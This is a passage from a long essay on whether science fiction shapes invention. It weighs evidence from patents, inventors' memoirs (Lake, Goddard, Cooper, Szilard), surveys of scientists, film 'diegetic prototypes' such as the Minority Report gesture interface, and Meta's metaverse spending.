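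Comparing dates can also miss real influence. An idea usually changes a great deal between a story and a working device, so the patent may look nothing like the story that inspired it.

### Formal citations

Patent law provides a more direct link between fiction and invention. To be patented, an invention must be new and not obvious to a skilled person who knows the "prior art", meaning what is already available to the public. Published fiction counts as prior art, so if an inventor took a device from a novel, the novel should in theory appear among the patent's references.

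When Charles Hall applied for a patent on a waterbed, the examiner rejected the application and cited Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land* (1961), in which a patient floats in the flexible skin of a "hydraulic bed". Hall got his patent only after he filed a revised application with technical details that Heinlein had not given. The examiner's citation is not evidence that Hall knew about the novel.

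The same goes for the films and books that lawyers bring up in court. When Apple was suing Samsung in 2011, Samsung argued that the iPad's design was not new, and pointed to the flat tablets that the astronauts use in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Samsung's lawyers were looking for anything that resembled an iPad, whether or not Apple's designers had seen it.

Patents rarely cite fiction, and the rules would keep such citations rare even if every inventor read novels. A single reference can show that an invention is not new only if it contains enough detail for a skilled person to make the invention, and few stories do. Applicants must disclose whatever they know that could bar their patent, but they need not disclose what inspired them. An engineer who grew up reading Isaac Asimov's robot stories can leave them out if a journal article already describes the same ideas. Examiners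 spend around eighteen hours on an application and look through earlier patents and technical journals, which are much easier to search than novels. Until 2000 the patent office did not publish the applications it rejected, so most of those that failed because a novelist had already described the idea are not public. Counting citations would therefore put fiction's influence near zero, whatever its real size.

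### Mentions in the text

Fiction also turns up in the body of patents, where applicants explain the background or illustrate a point. A Google Patents search for "Star Trek" in September 2025 returned 3,791 documents, fewer than one in 25,000 of the more than a hundred million in the database. A search for "Isaac Asimov" a month later returned 75. These numbers depend heavily on the wording of the search. A search for Asimov's surname near the words for his Three Laws of Robotics, the rules that keep his fictional robots from harming people, returned 112.

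Some of the mentions do suggest influence. In 1997 New York University applied for a patent on software for scripting animated characters, and the text refers to Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel *Snow Crash*. Stephenson coined the word "Metaverse" for a virtual world in which animated figures, or avatars, represent its users. The inventors noted that he mentions the importance of good tools for creating avatars but doesn't describe any. They presented their software as going beyond the novel because it also handles figures that act on their own and don't represent anyone. If this is how they worked, the novel gave them a problem and a vocabulary, but they had to find the technology themselves. The coined word also makes the link easier to trace, because it doesn't appear in patents from before the novel.

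General Electric's patent for a chamber that simulates conditions in space contains a similar passage. It describes the science in Jules Verne's *From the Earth to the Moon* as extremely plausible and notes that the novel deals with life support, re-entry and the recovery of the capsule.

Other mentions of fiction in patents are much weaker evidence that it gave inventors their ideas. A Google patent on web search uses Asimov and his novel *The Robots of Dawn* only as sample data, and any author and title would have done. One inventor renamed his database "AC" as a tribute to the computer in Asimov's story *The Last Question*, which suggests that he liked the story but not that it gave him the idea for the database. An applicant with a design for microsurgical tools mentioned *Fantastic Voyage*, about a tiny submarine inside a human body, largely to claim that the design had benefits science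 fiction had not anticipated.

It is often unclear who added a reference to fiction to a patent. Attorneys draft most patents, usually after the invention exists, and a well-known film can help an examiner picture an unfamiliar system. In 2022 the patent attorney Trenton Morton argued for the practice, giving the example of a drafter who compares a virtual meeting to a *Star Wars* hologram. So counting formal citations misses most of any influence fiction has, and counting mentions includes many patents that fiction probably didn't influence. Nobody knows how large either error is, so neither count can be used to correct the other.

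### Lake, Goddard and Cooper

What inventors say in memoirs and interviews can settle something that a patent usually can't, namely whether they had read the story.

In his autobiography, published in the 1930s, the American engineer Simon Lake called Jules Verne "the director-general of my life". He read *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* when he was ten or eleven, found fault with its submarine, the *Nautilus*, and set about improving it. He then read everything he could find about the problems of travelling under water. His patents of 1896 and 1900 describe vessels that work much like the *Nautilus*, which takes water into its tanks to dive and pumps it out to rise. When Lake completed his submarine, the *Argonaut*, Verne cabled his congratulations. Hrdy and Brean find this chain of events very hard to dispute.

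Verne's effect on submarines in general is much more doubtful. Robert Fulton had tested one, also called *Nautilus*, for Napoleon in 1800. John Philip Holland was also building submarines in America in the 1890s, and the US Navy bought one of his in 1900. Without Verne, Lake might have gone into another trade, but the navy would still have had its submarine. Writing about the future did not make H. G. Wells a good judge of the invention. Hrdy and Brean quote him as writing in 1901 that he could not imagine a submarine "doing anything but suffocate its crew and founder at sea".

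The rocket pioneer Robert Goddard, who drew on Verne at least indirectly, adopted his goal of leaving the Earth but rejected his method. In *From the Earth to the Moon*, a giant cannon fires a capsule with people inside. A cannon has to give the capsule all its speed within the length of the barrel. Even in a barrel half a mile long, a capsule that left fast enough to escape the Earth would accelerate at several thousand times the force of gravity, which would kill everyone on board. The rockets that Goddard patented in 1914 are in effect cannons pointing downwards. A slow, continuous explosion replaces the single bang, and the barrel itself flies, so it can gain speed gradually. Someone comparing the two designs would not guess that they were connected.

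Martin Cooper no longer says that Captain Kirk's communicator gave him the idea for the mobile phone. The claim that he thought of it after happening to see an episode of *Star Trek* dates from a 2005 television film, *How William Shatner Changed the World*, in which he endorsed it. In Good Times' *Cell Phone Inventor Martin Cooper on How His Technology Changed the World*, he calls this a mistake and explains, "This is show business! We don't worry about facts!"

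Engineers were developing cellular technology from the late 1950s, before *Star Trek* began in 1966, which makes it less likely that the show inspired the cell phone. Cooper gives most of the credit to competition. He says Motorola would not have started on cellular phones if AT&T had not tried to monopolize them. He had also noticed that airport staff carried Motorola's portable radios in their hands even when they had holsters. In December 1972, with a deadline the following March, he asked the designer Rudy Krolopp for a portable cell phone. Krolopp did not know what that was, so Cooper picked up an office telephone and told him to imagine it without the cord. Apparently Captain Kirk's communicator did not come up.

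Cooper now names a different story, the comic strip *Dick Tracy*, whose detective hero wears a two-way wrist radio. This is more plausible, but accounts differ. According to Good Times, Cooper read the strip as a child in the 1930s, whereas The Star's *He pioneered the cellphone* (2025) dates the wrist radio to 1946, when he was about seventeen. He may well have remembered it for the rest of his life, but it is unclear how much it influenced what Motorola built in 1973, since the company had many other reasons to build it. BGR's *Star Trek Played A Critical Role In The Invention Of Mobile Phones* still presents the *Star Trek* version as fact.

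Lake's account is more credible than Cooper's original version because Lake says specifically what he read and what he wanted to change, and because his patents share details with the novel. But he was recalling his childhood in old age, and most inventors never write such an account. Hardly anyone interviews the engineers behind the hundreds of thousands of ordinary patents granted every year.

### Szilard and *The World Set Free*

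Leo Szilard left an unusually detailed account of how he got the idea of the chain reaction. His *Reminiscences* (1968), which his widow and Kathleen Winsor edited from tape recordings, gives a novel by H. G. Wells a smaller part than popular versions of the story do.

Szilard evidently thought that Wells's novel *The World Set Free* had played some part in his staying in physics, because he begins his explanation of that choice with Wells. He read the novel in 1932, when he was not working in nuclear physics. That year in Berlin, Otto Mandl, who had introduced Wells's books to German readers, argued to him that mankind could save itself from endless wars only by setting out to leave the Earth. Szilard answered that if he ever came to agree, he would probably go into nuclear physics, because only atomic energy could take people beyond the solar system. He then put both the conversation and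 the novel out of his mind. By the summer of 1933 he was a refugee in London and strongly tempted to become a biologist. That September the idea of the chain reaction occurred to him as he crossed a street, and he didn't turn to biology until 1946.

Leo Szilard can't have taken the mechanism of the nuclear chain reaction from H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*. Szilard's idea was that if an element emitted two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it would sustain a reaction. The novel came out in 1914, and James Chadwick didn't discover the neutron until 1932. Wells's bombs contain an invented element that goes on exploding for weeks.

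The patents support the rest of Szilard's account. He filed his first application on 12 March 1934. He wrongly chose beryllium as the likely element because of an error in a published figure for the mass of helium. But the application contained the general theory, including the fact that the reaction needs a minimum size, and listed uranium and thorium among the unstable elements. Wells had convinced him that secrecy was necessary, so he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty. It was secret from 1936 until September 1949. Searching the patent record would not have revealed this influence, because a patent does not include the reasons for keeping it secret.

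People have made the story neater in retelling it. Szilard recalled that Wells had placed the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, "the year in which it actually occurred", but Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie made that discovery in January 1934. The physicist Herbert Anderson, who worked with Szilard's collaborator Enrico Fermi, asked what had prepared Szilard to invent the chain reaction and gave the "simple, albeit incomplete" answer that Szilard had read Wells. According to Wikipedia's article on *The World Set Free*, Wells met Szilard in 1929 and urged him to find an energy source that could take humankind to the stars. In Szilard's recollections, Mandl talked about leaving the Earth, in 1932.

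Szilard made a modest and fairly consistent claim, that Wells had shown him the danger. In a recollection on the American Institute of Physics website, he describes shaking hands with Fermi after the first chain reaction, in 1942, and telling him that it would go down as a black day in history. He says he knew the dangers because he had read Wells's novel, not because he was especially wise. Others were close behind him in the physics. In early 1939, a group in Paris around Frédéric Joliot-Curie and groups in New York around Fermi and Szilard found, within weeks of each other, that uranium gives off extra neutrons when it splits.

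### Careers

Hrdy and Brean conclude that science fiction does not usually contain enough information for anyone to make what it describes. The individual cases support this, since even Lake, who borrowed the most, had to work out the machinery himself. But Hrdy and Brean also conclude that fiction can give readers a motive to try, and can lead them into science or towards a broad subject such as space travel. They think it helps that stories come so early, because a novelist can interest a ten-year-old in a machine decades before anyone can build it, whereas patent law rewards only inventions that work.

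Several researchers have surveyed scientists to find out how common such inspiration is. Stanway (2022), in *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations*, put up a poster at a meeting of British astronomers and invited them to place a sticker on a chart. One axis ran from "loathe" to "love" of science fiction, and the other showed how far it had influenced their career or life choices. Of the 239 people who took part, 93% liked science fiction and 69% reported some influence. But they were only about a third of those attending in person, and the rest of the poster was about science fiction, which probably drew enthusiasts. The phrase "career or life choices" also covers much more than becoming an astronomer.

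Boissier (2024), in *On the links between Astronomy, Astronomers, and Science Fiction*, put similar questions to French astronomers online and got 110 replies. As in Britain, most of them loved science fiction (88%), but only 46% both loved it and felt influenced by it, compared with 66% in Britain. Boissier suspects that the French don't take the genre seriously enough to admit that it influenced them. If that is right, these surveys partly measure how respectable science fiction is. It is equally possible that the British respondents exaggerated its influence on them.

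Astronomers' shared taste for science fiction is also weak evidence that the fiction came before their interest in science. In an earlier survey of her own department, Stanway found that several astronomers had been interested in science before they discovered science fiction, and that for others the Moon landings or television documentaries had mattered more. She also cites a survey by Lindy Orthia of people interested in both science and the television series *Doctor Who*, most of whom had a science degree. At least three-quarters of those who answered a question about the series' influence saw no effect on their career or education. No one showed the same poster to people in other professions, so we don't know whether astronomers' tastes are unusual.

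Interviews give a better idea of what else influences scientists and engineers. *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers* uses oral histories from staff at NASA's Goddard centre to sort the influences on their careers into ten groups. Science fiction was one, alongside the space programme and formal and informal education. Sigma Xi's *Did Science Fiction Influence You?* reports that members of this scientific society answered with a resounding yes, but members whom science fiction hadn't influenced had little reason to reply.

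The evidence is weaker for artificial intelligence and robotics. A 2022 blog post from the London School of Economics (LSE) describes interviews with twenty AI researchers in Britain. What they read and watched played a role in their choice of career and research topic, how they explained their work and how they thought about its ethics. One researcher in network technology read Gibson's *Neuromancer* when it was published. The novel made his team think about a cooler interface but did not give them their research ideas. In the Business Insider article *HUMAN BRAINS ARE TOO PUNY*, Del Prado asked sixteen computer scientists, roboticists and entrepreneurs why they worked on intelligent machines. Some wanted to make their favourite science fiction real, while others had loved computers all their lives or hoped that AI would solve serious problems. Both groups are too small and unrepresentative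 to estimate what percentage of people in these fields are influenced by fiction.

Joseph Engelberger, who founded the first industrial robot company, said he became interested in robots by reading Asimov in the 1940s, when he was a physics student at Columbia University. In a passage on the blog xirdalium, Asimov recalls being amazed to learn this, because he had written the stories mainly to help pay for college. The company's central invention was a programmable mechanical arm by George Devol, who had applied for a patent on it in 1954, before he met Engelberger. Asimov's stories helped inspire Engelberger, who saw a business in Devol's invention.

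### An experiment on creativity

All of this evidence depends on what people remember or are willing to say. In *The impact of watching science fiction on the creativity of individuals*, Marozzo, Crupi and colleagues (2024) instead tested whether watching science fiction makes people more inventive immediately afterwards.

Researchers randomly assigned students at a European university to watch about 45 minutes of either *The Expanse*, a television series set in a future where people have colonised the solar system, or *The Rig*, a series about workers trapped on an oil platform. The students then wrote down as many ideas as they could for improving waste management in their city. Three judges rated the ideas from 1 to 7 for originality, number, variety and detail, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The final sample was 204 students.

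Overall, the science fiction made no significant difference. The average score was 2.98 after *The Expanse* and 2.68 after *The Rig*, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) scored 3.60 after *The Expanse* and 2.34 after *The Rig*, while other students scored 2.37 and 3.02. Marozzo and colleagues suggest that science fiction activates knowledge that STEM students already have, and may confuse or tire other students.

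The study used only one episode of each kind, so any difference could come from the programmes themselves rather than their genre. The students also didn't see *The Rig* as clearly free of science fiction, rating it 3.5 on a seven-point scale, against 5.5 for *The Expanse*. Students were not randomly assigned to study STEM, so some other trait of the STEM students could explain the result, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers measured creativity only once, within the hour, on a task unrelated to inventing a device.

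More seriously, the figures that the paper calls standard deviations agree with its significance tests only if they are really standard errors, which measure how uncertain an average is and shrink as the group grows. The figure for STEM students who watched *The Expanse* is four times that for the other students who watched it. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the group's size, the STEM group would have been about one-sixteenth the size of the other group, or roughly five people. Random assignment should not split students so unevenly, so there may be another explanation. If there isn't, the headline result depends on a handful of students, and the better-supported finding is the less encouraging one, that students outside STEM had less creative ideas after *The Expanse* than after *The Rig*.

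## Can a film win support for a technology that does not exist yet?

Inventors who took an idea from a story still had to work out how to build it, and they usually needed somebody else's money. A film may help more with raising the money than with the engineering. *The Future Is Now* (Kirby, 2010) gave this idea its usual name, the diegetic prototype. This is a technology that exists only in the world inside a film, which film scholars call the diegesis, but works there as an ordinary object. David Kirby, a former geneticist who studies how scientists advise film-makers, argues that such a device can persuade a large audience that a technology is needed, can work and will do good, which he calls its need, viability and benevolence.

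Engineers usually win support by building a working model. This costs money, often before anyone has agreed to provide it, and the model may break down in front of the people they hope to impress. Film-makers control everything on screen. The plot usually depends on the device, so it works in the story, and the characters use it as casually as a telephone. The story also includes someone who needs it, which is hard to do in a laboratory demonstration. Anyone with a projector can then repeat the demonstration with the same result.

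Kirby builds on "virtual witnessing", a term the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer used for seventeenth-century reports that described experiments in such detail that readers felt they had been in the room and came to accept the results. The comparison is useful, but it also shows a weakness of diegetic prototypes as evidence. A report of an experiment describes something that happened, and another scientist can repeat the experiment and get a different result. A film of an imaginary machine shows actors and special effects, so it gives viewers no evidence that the machine would work, even if it convinces them.

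Kirby argues that watching a device work is not enough to make people want it. Film-makers and their scientific advisers also have to write in a reason for the device that would hold outside the film, and leave out scenes that make it look dangerous. He calls such depictions "pre-product placements".

Some impossible machines in films also look convincing. In *The Core* (2003), a crew travels to the centre of the Earth. Kirby calls this a speculative scenario, because the film-makers made the journey look plausible while knowing it was impossible. People who create a diegetic prototype, by contrast, want the audience to think that the technology can and should exist. The distinction therefore rests on the makers' intentions, which viewers can't see. A viewer may take a gadget that nobody was promoting as a serious proposal, or ignore one that an adviser spent months on.

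### The artificial heart

The Canadian film *Threshold* (1981) fits Kirby's description closely. A surgeon, played by Donald Sutherland, gives a young woman a permanent artificial heart. Eleven doctors advised the film-makers. One of them, Robert Jarvik, modelled the film's heart on his own invention, the Jarvik-7. The early scenes show why such a device is needed. A patient waits for a donor, which one character describes as waiting for "one good motorcycle accident", and his body rejects the heart he receives. The fictional inventor reminds a sceptic that people once called the pacemaker unnatural. When the surgeon switches the artificial heart on, the audience hears a faint whirr and sees blood flowing through it. On 2 December 1982, surgeons at the University of Utah gave Barney Clark the first permanent artificial heart, a Jarvik-7.

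*Threshold* was released too late in the United States to have prepared the American public for Clark's operation. It closed the Toronto film festival in September 1981, but according to Erickson's synopsis on the database AllMovie, it had no American distribution until after the operation. The film channel TCM dates the American release to January 1983. Some American doctors saw it earlier, at a special showing in November 1981 at the Texas Heart Institute in Houston, where the crew had shot several scenes, but heart surgeons were not the anxious public that Kirby has in mind.

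The device was also ready, as the surgeon who operated on Clark says in University of Utah Health's *Q & A with William DeVries, MD* that he had already put about 200 artificial hearts into calves. Surgery also influenced the film. Texas Heart Institute's *Did You Know?* describes it as an adaptation of the work of Denton Cooley, another of its advisers. Cooley and Domingo Liotta had first implanted a total artificial heart in a patient in 1969. In 2019 a Houston museum showed *Threshold* to mark fifty years since that operation, and the surgeon Bud Frazier still offered the story as an example of life imitating art.

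Viewers disagreed about the film's message. Kirby stresses that the doctors keep assuring the patient that she will be the "same person", while in Erickson's synopsis she becomes depressed because she knows she is no longer altogether human. A reviewer for the magazine Cinema Canada was bored by the sales pitch, and thought the director hurried through the ethics and showed off the plastic and steel device "as if it were the Hope diamond".

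### Rockets

In the 1920s nobody would fund the rocket theorist Hermann Oberth's liquid-fuelled rocket until he had shown that it worked, and he couldn't show that without funds. Kirby compares this problem to applying for a research grant today. In 1928 the German director Fritz Lang hired Oberth to advise on *Frau im Mond* ("Woman in the Moon"). Lang and the studio, Ufa, also paid him to build a real two-metre rocket to launch at the premiere.

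Oberth had less than four months and little practical experience. His work caused a series of explosions, one of which almost blinded him, and he fled Berlin when he realised he would not finish in time. The film rocket, which he had based on one of his own designs, took off successfully on screen in October 1929. Other rocket enthusiasts then used the take-off scene in lectures and to raise money. The *New York Times* reported that people at one such evening in 1931 watched the footage as if it were a newsreel. Magazines and journals kept printing stills from the film until the 1950s.

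This is good evidence that the scene was useful to campaigners, but it is less clear how far it moved the people with money. Willy Ley gave the most vivid account of the premiere, in which the rocket's fiery jets sweep away the scepticism of an audience full of officials and diplomats. But Ley had helped found the German Rocket Society, worked on the film and written promotional articles for it, so he is not a neutral witness. Film critics were less enthusiastic about the story but admired the rocket scenes. Germans were also excited about rockets before Lang began the film. Experiments with rocket-powered cars had inspired his wife, Thea von Harbou, to write the novel behind it, so the film was partly a result of the enthusiasm it is supposed to have created.

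The only payment that certainly resulted from the film came from Ufa, and Oberth received it before anyone had seen a scene. Kirby goes further in an interview for his university's magazine, *Can 'The Martian' Get Us to Mars?*, telling Ferreira that the film ultimately led the German military to fund the rocket society. He cites no document or witness connecting the two. He also credits the film with the countdown. Rocket scientists had counted upwards, he says, and Lang reversed the order because an audience would not know when the counting was going to stop. If engineers did copy that from Lang, the film slightly changed the form of a technology that was coming anyway.

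*Destination Moon* (1950) had a more determined adviser in Robert Heinlein, a science fiction novelist and former naval engineer. He co-wrote the first script and filled dozens of pages with calculations of trajectories and fuel, none of which appear on screen. The producers then hired another writer, who added comedy, songs and a dude ranch. Heinlein spent five days writing a furious memo, arguing that an audience in the mood for musical comedy would not believe in a trip to the Moon, and got the additions removed. He also objected to a meteor shower because he thought a meteor was about as likely to hit a spaceship as a parked car. A Woody Woodpecker cartoon within the film explains how rockets work.

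Heinlein used minerals, patents and above all missiles to show in the film why the technology was needed. A general tells a room of industrialists that the first country able to launch missiles from the Moon will control the Earth. Heinlein fought to keep the speech when a possible backer worried about foreign markets. The *New York Times* critic Bosley Crowther singled out the speech as "arresting".

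In the interview with Ferreira, Kirby says the film "played a major role in convincing the public" that America had to reach the Moon. His article cites reviews and publicity material, but no survey of what people believed before and after seeing the film. Other things were also frightening Americans in 1950, and a news bulletin about the invasion of South Korea interrupted a radio version of the story. Kirby thinks the bulletin made Heinlein's argument more effective. He may be right, but that also means nobody can separate the effect of the film from the effect of the war. The United States did not commit to a Moon landing until 1961, after the Soviet Union had put a satellite and then a man into orbit.

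Kirby's most recent space example has led to much less. The makers of Disney's *Mission to Mars* (2000) paid the engineer Robert Zubrin for the rights to Mars Direct, his plan for reaching the planet, and several shots of the settlement look nearly identical to pictures in his book. Kirby thought Zubrin could not have hoped for more effective advocacy, but a quarter of a century later nobody has been to Mars.

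### Virtual reality and the gesture interface

The two computing films Kirby discusses needed to persuade fewer people, because a computer interface does not need taxpayer funding as a Moon rocket does, and a handful of investors may be enough.

Brett Leonard, the director of *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), was already a virtual reality enthusiast when producers offered him the rights to a Stephen King short story about a man who moves a lawnmower by telekinesis. He turned the story into a single scene in a film about virtual reality. He consulted pioneers such as Jaron Lanier, and the crew toured Sun Microsystems and Apple looking for technology the public had not yet seen. The film cost about $10 million and took $150 million worldwide. Leonard told Kirby that its success was a key to raising venture capital for his company, L-Squared Entertainment.

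*The Lawnmower Man* was a poor advertisement for virtual reality. Its hero uses the technology to try to take over the world's computers, and many of the technology's supporters were angry about the film. At best, it showed that virtual reality could work, but it also made it look harmful. Investors still provided money, though this may simply be because they like a director who has just turned $10 million into $150 million. The best-known result was another film, the IMAX 3-D *T-Rex: Back to the Cretaceous* (1998), which the director, Brett Leonard, calls the closest thing to immersive virtual reality that a narrative could offer.

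Kirby's best example is Steven Spielberg's *Minority Report* (2002). In the film, set in 2054, the detective John Anderton sorts through images on a large transparent screen by moving his hands in the air. John Underkoffler designed this interface. The film's designers had noticed his doctoral work on interactive technologies when they toured the MIT Media Lab.

Underkoffler treated the job as research and development. He worked out a complete language of gestures, drawing on sign language, the signals of air traffic controllers and SWAT teams, and a system of hand signs for teaching music, though the film uses only a fraction of it. He wrote a manual and a dictionary, and made training videos for the actors. He also suggested having the interface make a mistake. In one scene Anderton reaches out to shake someone's hand, and all his data slides into a corner of the screen. Viewers know that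 real computers make such mistakes, so the error made the interface more believable. It was also clever salesmanship, because people usually worry that gesture control will miss the user's movements, and here it responded to one that wasn't meant as a command.

After the film came out, people and companies asked Underkoffler whether the interface was real and, as he recalls it, "Can we pay you to build it if it is not real?" Kirby reports that these inquiries led to funding for a company, Oblong Industries, and to a contract with the defence firm Raytheon to develop gesture control for the American military. This evidence is more persuasive than that in the other cases, because people were asking about a specific device in a specific film. But Kirby heard it from Underkoffler, who was promoting the interface, and quotes none of the people who paid. Underkoffler had also been working on such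 interfaces before Spielberg's team met him. The film probably brought him money sooner, and from more people, than a good doctoral thesis would have.

### Intentions and effects

Kirby says his article concerns the decisions that film-makers and advisers took during production, which he reconstructs from interviews, letters and studio papers. These are excellent sources for what Heinlein wanted audiences to believe. Kirby's evidence for what audiences did come to believe consists of box-office figures, reviews and the recollections of people who made the films, and he refers readers to historians of spaceflight for the rest.

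He also says that he chose his cases "to best demonstrate" how people construct diegetic prototypes. That is reasonable in an article that introduces a concept, but cases chosen this way can't show how often the method works. Finding out would require listing the films whose advisers were promoting a technology and counting how many of those technologies then found backers.

*Minority Report* alone would add several failures to such a list. Spielberg invited scientists, engineers and futurists to a meeting to imagine Washington in 2054, and his team collected the results in a document known as the "2054 bible". *Precog visions* (Glenhaber and Sridharan, 2024), a study of the film's afterlife published in *Social Studies of Science*, describes what happened to the other advisers. Two urban planners, William Mitchell and Peter Calthorpe, could not talk Spielberg out of a city of towers that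 looked to them like 1950s science fiction. Another participant, the journalist Joel Garreau, said that no future was acceptable if it got in the way of the chase scenes. An adviser who wants to promote a technology therefore first needs a director who happens to like how it looks.

Some technologies that nobody was promoting did better. Underkoffler also worked on the film's surveillance systems, which it presents as sinister. He told Kirby in 2005 that many of them had already advanced beyond what the film predicted, and that he found this disturbing.

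### *Minority Report* in the technology press

Glenhaber and Sridharan studied what happens to a diegetic prototype after its film leaves cinemas. They searched the technology magazine *Wired*'s website for articles from 2002 to 2020 that mention *Minority Report*, and added coverage from publications such as *The Verge* and *TechCrunch*. *Wired* alone had published more than 200 articles comparing a new technology with the film. They followed three technologies through this coverage: gesture interfaces, targeted advertising and predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime.

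Journalists credited *Minority Report* with many things that aren't in it. They mentioned the film when writing about algorithms that predict car crashes, brain scans that are supposed to measure intelligence, a desk with three built-in screens and the control system of a winery. Shops in the film recognise the hero by scanning his eyes, and he has to have his eyeballs replaced to escape, but one *Wired* article recalled a chip inside his body. The press almost never mentioned the film's police jetpacks or the batons that make people vomit.

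The advertisements show how loose the comparison can be. In the film, billboards scan the eyes of passers-by and address them by name. Companies including Lexus and Nokia paid a total of $25 million to show their imaginary future products in the film. Reporters later announced that this kind of advertising had arrived when they saw billboards that pick up phone signals, wearable radio tags and apps that send offers to people near a shop. None of the products they compared with the film identified anyone by the retina. The difference matters to anyone who doesn't want to be followed, because a person can leave a phone at home.

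Predictive policing shows that a film's effect on a technology may depend little on what its makers intended. In *Minority Report*, three people with psychic powers foresee murders while lying in a tank, wired to a computer. No adviser hoped to sell this, and by Kirby's definition it is closer to a speculative scenario, but it became the most politically useful part of the film. Opponents of police software, including a blogger for the American Civil Liberties Union in 2016, warned that the film was coming true. One supplier, PredPol, had a section on its website headed "Why PredPol is not like Minority Report". The film made the software harder to sell, but the firms still found police departments willing to buy it.

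Companies have encouraged comparisons with *Minority Report* to promote their products. In 2007, a manager promoting Microsoft's Surface, a table with a touch screen, promised that it would "feel like Minority Report". Underkoffler also courted journalists, and *Wired* had close ties to the Media Lab, which may be why his interface received more attention than anything else in the film. Some articles that say the film has come true are lightly edited company advertising.

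Glenhaber and Sridharan conclude that by using the film in this way, the press helps shape how such technologies develop, and that a sociotechnical imaginary passes between film and reality. The articles they collected plainly show journalists reinterpreting what they saw. The evidence that this affects the technologies themselves is thinner, because they read what reporters wrote but did not ask engineers, investors or customers whether it had changed a decision. They also collected only articles that mention the film, so they can't tell how much coverage of gesture control left it out.

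### What became of the gesture interface

The film's most famous device did reach the shops, but for use in the living room rather than the office. In 2010 Microsoft released the Kinect, a camera that let people control video games by moving their bodies, and one journalist wrote that it had fulfilled its "Minority Report destiny". Cameras could follow a jump or a dance step much more easily than the small finger movements needed to sort documents. The later Leap Motion controller could follow individual fingers, but in 2015 a *Wired* reviewer still doubted that anyone would want to "wave their hands around at work all day".

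Viewers can judge from a film whether a technology is needed, viable and benevolent, but not whether using it would tire their arms. Anderton's interface only has to look good for a few minutes with a fit actor in front of it, whereas an office worker would have to use it for eight hours. Glenhaber and Sridharan count this as a limit on diegetic prototyping. It is quite a serious one, because the film helped to raise money for a use of the technology that most people turned out not to want.

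Oblong Industries kept trying to sell it to offices. Its main product, Mezzanine, let people in a meeting share and move images across several screens, but they used a hand-held wand to do so. TaoWeave's *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026) describes the company's later history. Glowpoint, a listed video conferencing company, bought Oblong Industries in 2019 and took the name Oblong the following year. The pandemic then hurt sales of conference room equipment. In 2025 the company announced that it would discontinue Mezzanine. It spent $10,000 on research for the product that year, and by December it had seven full-time employees.

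That same month the company changed its name again, to TaoWeave, and described itself as a "digital asset treasury company" (TaoWeave, 2025). About two-thirds of its assets were in the cryptocurrency TAO. By August 2026 it had made its first operating investment in AI, according to Evertiq's *TaoWeave expands into physical AI with investment in Manako Labs* (2026).

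## Have technology companies built what novels and films described?

Oblong Industries had a gesture interface linked to a famous film but not much money, so it might conceivably have found more customers by spending more. Facebook, which had plenty of money, renamed itself Meta in October 2021 and set out to build the metaverse, a term Neal Stephenson coined in his novel *Snow Crash* (1992). Other companies have also named a story as their inspiration. Sometimes the story gave them a goal, but often it supplied only a name, a look or some publicity.

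### The metaverse before Facebook

In Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*, a hacker called Hiro puts on goggles and enters a computer-generated world that he shares with other users. In a passage that the business newsletter Stratechery quotes, a computer draws a slightly different picture for each eye and changes it seventy-two times a second. Facebook's first Quest headset, released in 2019, also refreshed its picture seventy-two times a second. The match is almost certainly a coincidence, because engineers choose a refresh rate to suit the display and to keep wearers from feeling sick.

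Stephenson claims little credit for the idea of online worlds with avatars. In *My Prodigal Brainchild*, an essay published in March 2026, he calls such worlds "sort of obvious" once computers have graphics and an internet connection. An earlier online world, Habitat, already had avatars, and he thinks people would have invented such worlds repeatedly if he had never written the book. He takes credit only for the name, which many technical people came across in his book.

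Neal Stephenson may be too modest about the influence of his novel *Snow Crash*, because some of its readers went on to build virtual-reality hardware. In 2012 the programmer Michael Abrash, then at the games company Valve, wrote that reading the novel had set him on the path to Valve. Two years later he became chief scientist of Oculus, the headset maker that Facebook had just bought. Abrash was already a graphics expert when he read *Snow Crash*, so it probably influenced the direction of his career rather than starting it.

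As early as 1988, John Walker of the design software company Autodesk proposed a "cyberpunk initiative" to build, within twelve months, a doorway into the cyberspace of Gibson's *Neuromancer*. Its motto was "Reality isn't enough any more." Autodesk is still known for its design software rather than for virtual worlds.

### Why Facebook wanted a metaverse

In a 2015 memo to colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg predicted that virtual and augmented reality would become the next major computing platform after mobile phones in about ten years. He wanted Facebook to have a stronger position in it than it had on phones. The word "metaverse" does not appear in the memo, according to Pixel Envy's *The Metaverse Fever Dream*, a blogger's history of the company's metaverse project. Zuckerberg told investors in 2018 that one of his great regrets was that the company had not helped shape the mobile platforms.

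Facebook reaches most of its users through phones that run Apple's or Google's software, and Apple and Google set the rules for apps and charge commission on many sales. If people moved to headsets, Facebook could own the platform. In Meta's *Founder's Letter, 2021* (2021), Zuckerberg complains about living under other companies' rules, says that high fees for developers are stifling innovation, and promises low fees where possible. Pixel Envy calculates that Meta's combined fees on a sale in its virtual world, Horizon Worlds, could reach 47.5%.

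Zuckerberg and others used "metaverse" twenty times on Facebook's earnings call for the second quarter of 2021, and the company was renamed Meta in October. Zuckerberg's letter about the new name never mentions *Snow Crash*. He explains that he used to study Classics and that "meta" comes from the Greek for "beyond". Ali Rıza Taşkale, in Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026), writes that Zuckerberg took the name from the novel. This is true indirectly, since he uses Stephenson's word "metaverse" throughout the letter. But Facebook had bought a headset company seven years earlier, for a commercial reason that did not depend on any story. The novel's clearest contribution to Meta is therefore the company's name. It may also have influenced the company's goal through engineers such as Abrash, which would not show up in a memo about strategy.

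### Spending and demand

Meta reports the results of its Reality Labs division separately, so readers can check whether years of investment produced customers. The figures below come from Meta's annual results, the latest published in January (Meta, 2026).

| Year | Reality Labs revenue ($ billion) | Operating loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.27 | 10.19 |
| 2022 | 2.16 | 13.72 |
| 2023 | 1.90 | 16.12 |
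| 2024 | 2.15 | 17.73 |
| 2025 | 2.21 | 19.19 |

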